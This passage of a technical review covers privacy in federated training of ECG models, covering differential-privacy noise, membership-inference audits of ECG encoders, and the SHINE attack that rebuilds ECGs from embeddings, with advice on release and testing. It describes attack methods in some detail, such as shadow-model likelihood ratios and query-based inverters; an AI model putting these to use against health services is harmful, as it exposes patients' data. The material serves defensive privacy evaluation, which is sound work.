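| 1,000,000 | 0.00007 times $C$ | 0.07 times $C$ |

With 20 phones, the noise is almost four times as long as the largest possible update. In practice it is even longer, because reaching ε = 4 over 20 rounds with everyone taking part needs a $\sigma$ of about 5. A study with 20 wearers can't train this model with a meaningful guarantee for each person, but a watch maker with a million customers probably can. If every phone has to add the full noise itself, it takes a million phones to get the accuracy that 1,000 would give with noise added once, which is a strong reason to combine differential privacy with secure aggregation.

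Sharing fewer weights also helps. If the builder trained the encoder on public ECGs and the phones trained only Cardio-FL's 51-weight classifier, the noise vector would be about a tenth as long. The phones would then need labelled heartbeats, which most wearers can't provide.

In a federation of hospitals, clipping each hospital's whole update and adding noise would hide whether that hospital took part. This is far more protection than patients need, and with seven hospitals the noise would ruin the model. Each hospital should instead group its recordings by patient, then compute and clip one gradient per patient. Knolle and colleagues used a simpler method in their study of memorisation, keeping only each patient's latest ECG. This cut the training data by about 70%, from 475,512 recordings to 146,332 in MIMIC-ECG and from 6.1 million to 1.8 million in the Harvard-Emory data. Accuracy fell,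 partly because of the noise and partly because of the smaller dataset. The researchers expect methods that keep several recordings per patient to do better on large datasets.

Differential privacy applied per patient still has gaps. A person with duplicate entries in a hospital's database is counted as two patients, which weakens that person's protection, and data from one relative can reveal something about another whose heart is similar.

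### Which attacks noise has weakened

| What the researchers measured | Unit | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity output, 15 people (Can) | Unclear | 15 | Accuracy fell from 92% to 47% |
| Identity output, 55 people (Can) | Unclear | 15 | Accuracy fell from 89% to 38% |
| Membership inference on finished models (Knolle and colleagues, *Disparate privacy risks*) | Recording | 1 | Weaker, but above the limit for some patients |
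| Effect of earlier ECGs on later predictions (Knolle and colleagues, *Memorisation bias*) | Recording | 1 | Still present in a substantial share |
| Same, MIMIC-ECG | Patient | 1 to 100 | No later ECGs affected |

None of these studies tested an attack on the updates from a heart model. The PTB-XL study lists gradient inversion and membership inference among the threats its noise protects against, but leaves testing them to future work. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* also describes its noise as protection against reconstruction. Such protection is plausible even at ε = 13.4, since rebuilding a whole signal takes far more information than guessing whether someone took part, but the formal guarantee alone doesn't establish it.

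Inferring sex, age or illness from an update is harder to prevent. Each phone can protect these facts by adding enough noise to its whole update that the server operator can barely distinguish it from any other phone's. Adding only enough noise to hide individual recordings does not protect these facts. If the server adds the noise after receiving the updates, its operator can still run every attack described earlier.

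A builder should therefore repeat the reconstruction and attribute tests with the noise added, using exactly what the adversary would see. If an attack beats the limit set by ε, the software has a bug or the unit of privacy is wrong. If the attack fails, the result supports the choice of noise but doesn't replace the guarantee, because a better attack may still succeed.

### Does accuracy fall more for rare conditions?

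Differential privacy has to hide the influence of any one person, which also makes it hard to learn from a handful of people. Suppose 1,000 wearers take part in a round, and five of them have an unusual rhythm. With $C$ = 1, those five can move the model by at most 5 in the direction that would help it recognise their rhythm, while 200 wearers with a common condition can move it by up to 200 in the direction that helps with theirs. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 in each direction would hardly affect what the model learns about the common condition, but it could hide the rare rhythm completely.

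Clipping adds to the problem. Rare abnormal beats tend to have the largest gradients, so clipping shrinks the most informative examples the most.

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle and colleagues argue that a trade-off between privacy and accuracy is probably inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. They cite theoretical work suggesting that a model must memorise unusual examples to reach the best possible accuracy. They also found that patients from small groups were often the most exposed to membership inference, so the patients who most need the noise that differential privacy adds may also lose the most accuracy from it. They are still optimistic overall, citing studies in which models with strong privacy guarantees lost little accuracy.

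The ECG studies don't settle the question. Agrawal and colleagues included only diagnoses with at least 15,000 examples. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle and colleagues report the accuracy of their noisy models as an average over 15 or 36 categories, so the average doesn't show which conditions lost accuracy.

The PTB-XL study gives separate results for four kinds of abnormality and concludes that noise didn't seriously harm the detection of any of them. But the AUCs for all four are between 0.447 and 0.496, slightly worse than guessing, with or without noise. Few ECGs in the data belong to more than one category, so the overall AUC should be close to an average of these four. It can't be 0.74 if all of them are below 0.5. The researchers attribute the low figures to training without labels, but that doesn't resolve the contradiction.

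To measure how the noise affects detection of each condition, a builder has to compare the share of cases found by models trained with and without it, at the same false positive rate. For a rare condition, the test set needs enough patients with that condition to make the comparison meaningful. If the model trained with noise misses too many cases, the builder can recruit more people with the condition or train for it on recordings that patients have agreed to share.

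## Releasing the trained model and its outputs

A model trained with federated learning can leak information about its training recordings even if every update was protected. Training fits the model's weights to those recordings, whether they are stored in one database or across many phones. Anyone who can use the finished model can therefore test how it handles a particular person's ECG without seeing any updates.

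Like a model returned by a single client, a finished model tends to have a lower loss on data from people who helped to train it. Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, using simulated federations that trained models to recognize handwriting. The attacker had samples of a person's writing, not necessarily the ones used in training, and counted how many had a loss below a threshold. To set the threshold, the attacker needed people whose participation was already known. With as few as five such people, the attacks reached F1 scores of up to 0.8.

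The federated model leaked about as much as one trained on pooled data, and both leaked more than models that organisations had trained alone. The attacks worked less well on text from Shakespeare, where the data from different speakers are very similar. Heartbeats are probably closer to handwriting, because they differ so much between people.

### What each form of release gives away

| What others receive | Example | What an attacker can do with it |
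|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | "Irregular rhythm" | Check whether the model is unusually accurate for one person |
| A score | A probability of 83%, or a reconstruction error | Compare one person's score with those of outsiders |
| An embedding | A list of 256 numbers | Match people, infer age or sex, try to rebuild the ECG |
| The weights | The whole model | All of the above, with unlimited queries |

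Diagnoses and scores mainly put the people in the training data at risk. An embedding also puts later users at risk because it describes the ECG they just sent.

A model's weights can reveal training data even to an attacker who has no recordings to test. *Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain* describes earlier attacks that rebuilt training images from the weights alone. They recovered the embeddings first, then turned them into images. Those attacks targeted fine-tuned models, which are trained further on a smaller dataset. Some heart models are already public, and as with public datasets, nobody can take back the copies. UHN's *Harnessing AI to Decode the Heart* (2025) announces one that learned from unlabelled ECGs and that others can adapt to new tasks.

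If the clients are customers' phones, they receive the shared weights in every round, so the builder has in effect released the model before training ends, even if the public only sees its diagnoses.

### An audit of four ECG encoders

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues published an audit of membership inference on finished ECG encoders. They trained four types of encoder on each of five public datasets, using ten-second single-lead windows, and then tried to work out whose recordings were in the training data.

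Two of the encoders, SimCLR and TS2Vec, are contrastive. Training makes two randomly altered copies of each window and moves their embeddings closer together, while moving the embeddings of different windows apart. The other two are masked autoencoders, one using a convolutional network and the other a transformer, which learn to fill in hidden parts of a window.

The attackers had three kinds of access:

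- **A score.** For a masked autoencoder, this was the error in rebuilding the hidden parts. For a contrastive encoder, it was the similarity between the embeddings of two altered copies of a window. The attacker averaged each person's 50 highest-scoring windows out of up to 2,000, counting a low error as a high score.
- **Statistics of many scores.** A small neural network used the mean, standard deviation, maximum and 90th percentile of a person's scores.
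- **Embeddings.** The attacker averaged each person's embeddings and measured the distance to the five nearest known participants. If those distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.2. A smaller average counts as stronger evidence of participation.

The table gives the AUCs for these three kinds of access, in that order:

| Training data | SimCLR | TS2Vec | Masked, convolutional | Masked, transformer |
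|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB (wearable ECGs) | 0.91 / 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.53 / 0.61 |
| CHFDB (heart failure) | 0.58 / 0.62 / 1.00 | 0.60 / 0.56 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.73 / 0.55 |
| LTDB (long recordings) | 0.59 / 0.59 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.53 / 0.60 / 0.52 | 0.57 / 0.56 / 0.51 |
| MIT-BIH | 0.64 / 0.59 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.59 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.59 / 0.54 |
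| SHAREE (high blood pressure) | 0.64 / 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.49 / 0.67 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.59 / 0.52 |

Using embeddings from either contrastive encoder, the attacker separated participants from outsiders perfectly in BUTQDB and CHFDB. In SHAREE, the largest dataset, the attacker's AUC with embeddings was only 0.52 to 0.69.

Reconstruction error could reveal more than embeddings. For the convolutional autoencoder on BUTQDB, reconstruction error alone gave an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for embeddings. The more elaborate attack on score statistics did worse than the plain score in 10 of the 20 cases, perhaps because its network was trained on data from so few people.

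### How few people the small tests hold

The 344,660 windows from BUTQDB start five seconds apart, so together they cover about 20 days. Each recording lasts at least a day, so the dataset can't include more than about 20 people.

Wang and colleagues don't give the number of people in each test, but the hit rates suggest it. For embeddings, every rate in BUTQDB and CHFDB is a multiple of one-seventh, which points to seven participants. The same reasoning gives 3 for LTDB, 23 for MIT-BIH and 69 for SHAREE. The attacker's threshold was meant to allow 1% false positives, and at that threshold the attack found:

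| Training data | SimCLR | TS2Vec | Masked, convolutional | Masked, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| CHFDB | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| LTDB | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| MIT-BIH | 8 of 23 | 7 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 3 of 23 |
| SHAREE | 18 of 69 | 19 of 69 | 10 of 69 | 4 of 69 |

A test this small can't confirm a false positive rate of 1%. Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of participants and outsiders. With seven outsiders, one false positive would make the rate 14%, and even with none, the true rate could be as high as 41%. With 69 outsiders and no false positives, the true rate could still be about 5%. The paper's "advantage" figures should be the hit rate minus the measured false positive rate, but they are always the hit rate minus exactly 1%, which is the target rate.

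The AUCs for LTDB are also odd. With three participants and three outsiders, an AUC must be a multiple of 1/9, or of 1/18 if there are ties, so 0.68 is impossible. The researchers may have used more outsiders for LTDB or combined several runs.

The perfect scores are very unlikely to be luck, though, because random scores would perfectly separate seven participants from seven outsiders only once in 3,432 tries. The attack detected a difference between the two groups, but that difference may have been something other than participation.

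### Did the attack recognise the person or the dataset?

The main weakness of the audit is that the outsiders came from other datasets. For an encoder trained on CHFDB, all the participants had heart failure, while most of the outsiders didn't. An attack could tell the two groups apart by illness without detecting any effect of training.

The equipment also differed. BUTQDB's recordings were sampled at 1,000 Hz and SHAREE's at 128 Hz before the researchers converted everything to 250 Hz. A signal sampled at 128 Hz can't contain frequencies above 64 Hz, and converting it doesn't add them, so their absence could reveal that a recording came from SHAREE.

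*PhysioTRACE* (2026) shows that ECG embeddings can carry information about the recording device. It tested a classifier on embeddings from ECGFounder, a public ECG encoder, using recordings from two devices. The AUC was 0.943 when device and diagnosis were linked as in the original data, 0.910 when they were not linked, and 0.878 when the link was reversed, so the classifier was evidently using the device as a clue to the diagnosis.

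The embedding attack is especially prone to this problem because it only measures whether someone resembles known participants. It might work just as well on an encoder trained only on other people's ECGs. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by running the attack on such an encoder, but they report no such control.

They acknowledge that the test does not separate the effect of participation from differences between datasets, and argue that recognising the dataset is a privacy risk in itself. That is true if an attacker has a recording of unknown origin and learns that it came from a heart failure clinic. But an insurer with a recording from someone's watch wants to know whether that person joined the clinic's study. An attack that recognises the clinic's equipment would probably classify the watch recording as a non-participant's, even if the person had taken part.

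The audit is therefore good evidence that outputs from ECG encoders can reveal where a recording came from, but weak evidence that they reveal who took part in training.

### Tests with outsiders from the same dataset

Koren, Goldsteen and colleagues avoided the problem in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (2024) by taking participants and outsiders from the same collection of twelve-lead ECGs. They used 600 people, trained the models on data from 42.5% of them and kept another 42.5% as outsiders. The models received 100 measurements, or a fifth of a second of ECG, and predicted the next 1 to 30. The attacker compared these predictions with the real measurements, using the overall error and how well the model had predicted the trend and any repeating pattern.

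| Forecasting model | Weights | Average AUC | Participants found at 1% false positives, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 800 | 0.58 | 3% |
| TCN | 1,000 | 0.56 | 2% |
| LSTM | 34,000 | 0.56 | 4% |
| NFT | 130,000 | 0.56 | 3% |
| TimesNet | 160,000 | 0.72 | 36% |
| PatchTST | 3,000,000 | 0.83 | 99% |

The two largest models leaked most, and four of the six leaked little. The 99% result came from an attack that used only the repeating pattern, and the rate fell to 51% when the attacker also used the trend. Extra information shouldn't lower the rate that much, so the attack may be unstable and the 99% result should be treated with some caution.

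The researchers also sampled 450 windows from about 255 participants, so some people contributed more than one. An attack trained on one window might recognise the same person in another. But this would have helped the attack against all six models, so it can't explain why PatchTST leaked so much more than the others.

Koren and colleagues attacked single windows, but an attacker with a wearable recording has thousands of windows from the same person. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) measured how much the additional windows help. They trained forecasting models on EEGs (brain recordings) from 20 people at a time. The outsiders were 20 other people from the same collection.

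Their attacker trains 64 "shadow" models that imitate the real one, some with the target's data and some without. Suppose the error on a window averages 0.20 for shadow models trained with it and 0.30 for those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both. If the released model's error is 0.21, that error is about five times as likely if the window was in the training data as if it wasn't. The attacker calculates this ratio for each of the target's windows and multiplies the results. Even a ratio of 1.2 per window gives 6.2 over ten windows, if their errors are independent.

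This attack found 7.4% of single windows at a false positive rate of 0.1% against one of the two models, but it found every participant with no false alarms. It found at most 35% of participants against the other model. These figures assume that the attacker can train copies on the target's own data. An attacker who could train copies only on other people's data found at most 42% of participants from the first model and 19% from the second, using the best of several attacks.

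In a separate test on household electricity data, leakage fell as the researchers trained on data from more people. So the two better-controlled studies support one part of the ECG audit's conclusion, that a model trained on a small group is riskier. They also suggest that a large model is riskier than a small one.

### Rebuilding an ECG from its embedding

Some companies run ECG foundation models, which are encoders meant for reuse in many tasks, as cloud services. A customer sends an ECG and gets an embedding back. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion from ECG Foundation Model*, designed an attack called SHINE that turns such an embedding back into an ECG. It has three steps:

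1. The attacker sends a limited number of ECGs to the service, keeps the embeddings that come back, and trains a "mapper" to imitate the service.
2. The mapper produces embeddings for many more signals, which gives the attacker a large set of matching pairs without further queries.
3. The attacker trains an "inverter" on these pairs to turn embeddings into ECGs, then applies it to a victim's embedding.

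The attacker needs the victim's embedding, which could come from a leaked database, and the ability to query the service, which an ordinary customer account could provide. The attacker does not need the model's weights or training data.

Lee and colleagues tested the attack on four foundation models: ECGFounder, MERL, ECGFM-KED and ST-MEM. They trained the attack on PTB-XL and rebuilt ECGs from another public collection, CPSC2018, so the attacker didn't need recordings from the same source as the victims. To measure how much medical information survived, they ran the same disease classifiers on the original and rebuilt signals. In the best case, ST-MEM with 1,000 queries, the AUC on rebuilt ECGs was 99.6% of the AUC on the originals.

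The 99.6% refers only to disease classification, not to the accuracy of the rebuilt waveforms. The researchers measured that separately, using waveform error, correlation and the intervals between parts of the beat. A signal can keep the signs of a disease while losing small details that identify its owner. To find out whether the rebuilt signals still identify their owners, a builder would have to run them through the identification test described earlier.

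An attacker could also learn the diagnosis by classifying the embedding directly, without rebuilding the ECG. But a rebuilt ECG works with other software. The attacker could run it through a detector for a different illness, or compare it with an ECG from another company whose encoder produces incompatible embeddings.

If both recordings went through the same encoder, the attacker may be able to compare their embeddings without rebuilding the signal. Akalin and Domanska-Akalin, in *Stability and individuality of ECG foundation model embeddings*, recorded two healthy adults with a portable device over 20 days. Each person's embeddings varied less over time than they differed from the other person's. Two people are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the result fits the evidence that ECGs stay recognisable for months.

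### Why these results matter for a federated model

Neither the ECG audit nor SHINE used federated training. SHINE still applies to federated models because it doesn't depend on how the service trained its encoder. An embedding that keeps enough information for many medical tasks may also keep enough to rebuild much of the signal.

Training affects how well membership inference works by determining how closely the final weights fit each person's data. Federated averaging approximates training on pooled data, and Suri and colleagues found similar leakage from both. Nobody seems to have repeated their comparison with heart signals.

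How much a trained model leaks about each person depends more on the number of people in the training data than on the training method. A federation of 20 wearers is similar to the small cohorts in these tests, while one with a million wearers should leak much less about each of them. Federated training may therefore reduce this leak indirectly if it lets a builder include far more people than a central study could.

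### Choices at release

#### Return less

A service that returns only a diagnosis reveals no more than one that also returns the probability behind it. In some of the audit's tests, reconstruction error was a strong clue to membership in the training data, so an anomaly detector that relies on it should output only "normal" or "abnormal". If another program needs the embedding, it is safer to run the model and that program on the same phone and send out only the result.

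This helps only if the model stays on a server. A user who has the weights can compute the reconstruction error and embeddings directly.

#### Limit queries

SHINE's best result took 1,000 queries, so limiting each account to fewer might make the attack less accurate. But a wearer who continuously sends an ECG in ten-second windows makes 8,640 queries a day, and an attacker can open several accounts. A limit suits a service that handles occasional 30-second ECGs better than one for continuous monitoring. It also does little against membership inference. Johansson and colleagues found that their attack, which infers whether a person's data was used in training, stayed strong when the attacker had only a small fraction of that person's windows.

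#### Train with noise

Differential privacy limits membership inference for every form of release, including the weights, provided that the guarantee covers all of a person's data. Suri and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced leakage in their federations but made the model less accurate.

A weak differential privacy guarantee may stop some attacks but not others. In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, Bertoli (2026) attacked models from a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, in which four clients had trained on soybean genes. At ε = 200, a standard attack failed, but one that combined seven attack models with the loss still detected members of the training data. The targets were the clients' own models, trained on very few plants, so the final shared model would probably leak less.

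Noise in training doesn't protect users from SHINE, because the embedding comes from a new ECG that they send afterwards.

#### Test before release

The builder should plan this test before training starts, because it needs people whom the model has never seen:

1. Each hospital sets aside some patients, or the operator sets aside some phones, and keeps them out of training.
2. After training, the tester attacks the model using exactly what the release will expose.
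3. The tester scores people instead of windows, using both the recordings from training and others from a different day.
4. The tester repeats the attack on a control model trained without any of these people. If it works equally well there, it isn't detecting participation.
5. The tester reports the hit rate at a fixed false positive rate, along with the number of people.

*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) follows the first step by drawing members and non-members from the same distribution. The tester also needs about 300 non-members, with no false positives among them, to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1%.

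In a federation, no single party has everyone's recordings, so the clients have to run the attack themselves. They can send only the numbers of hits and false alarms, which secure aggregation can add up. *FPLIER* (2026), a federated system for biological data, lets each client attack the trained model with its own data. A client that finds too much leakage can block the release and leave the federation. Its data will still have shaped the weights, so the others would have to retrain without that data before releasing anything.
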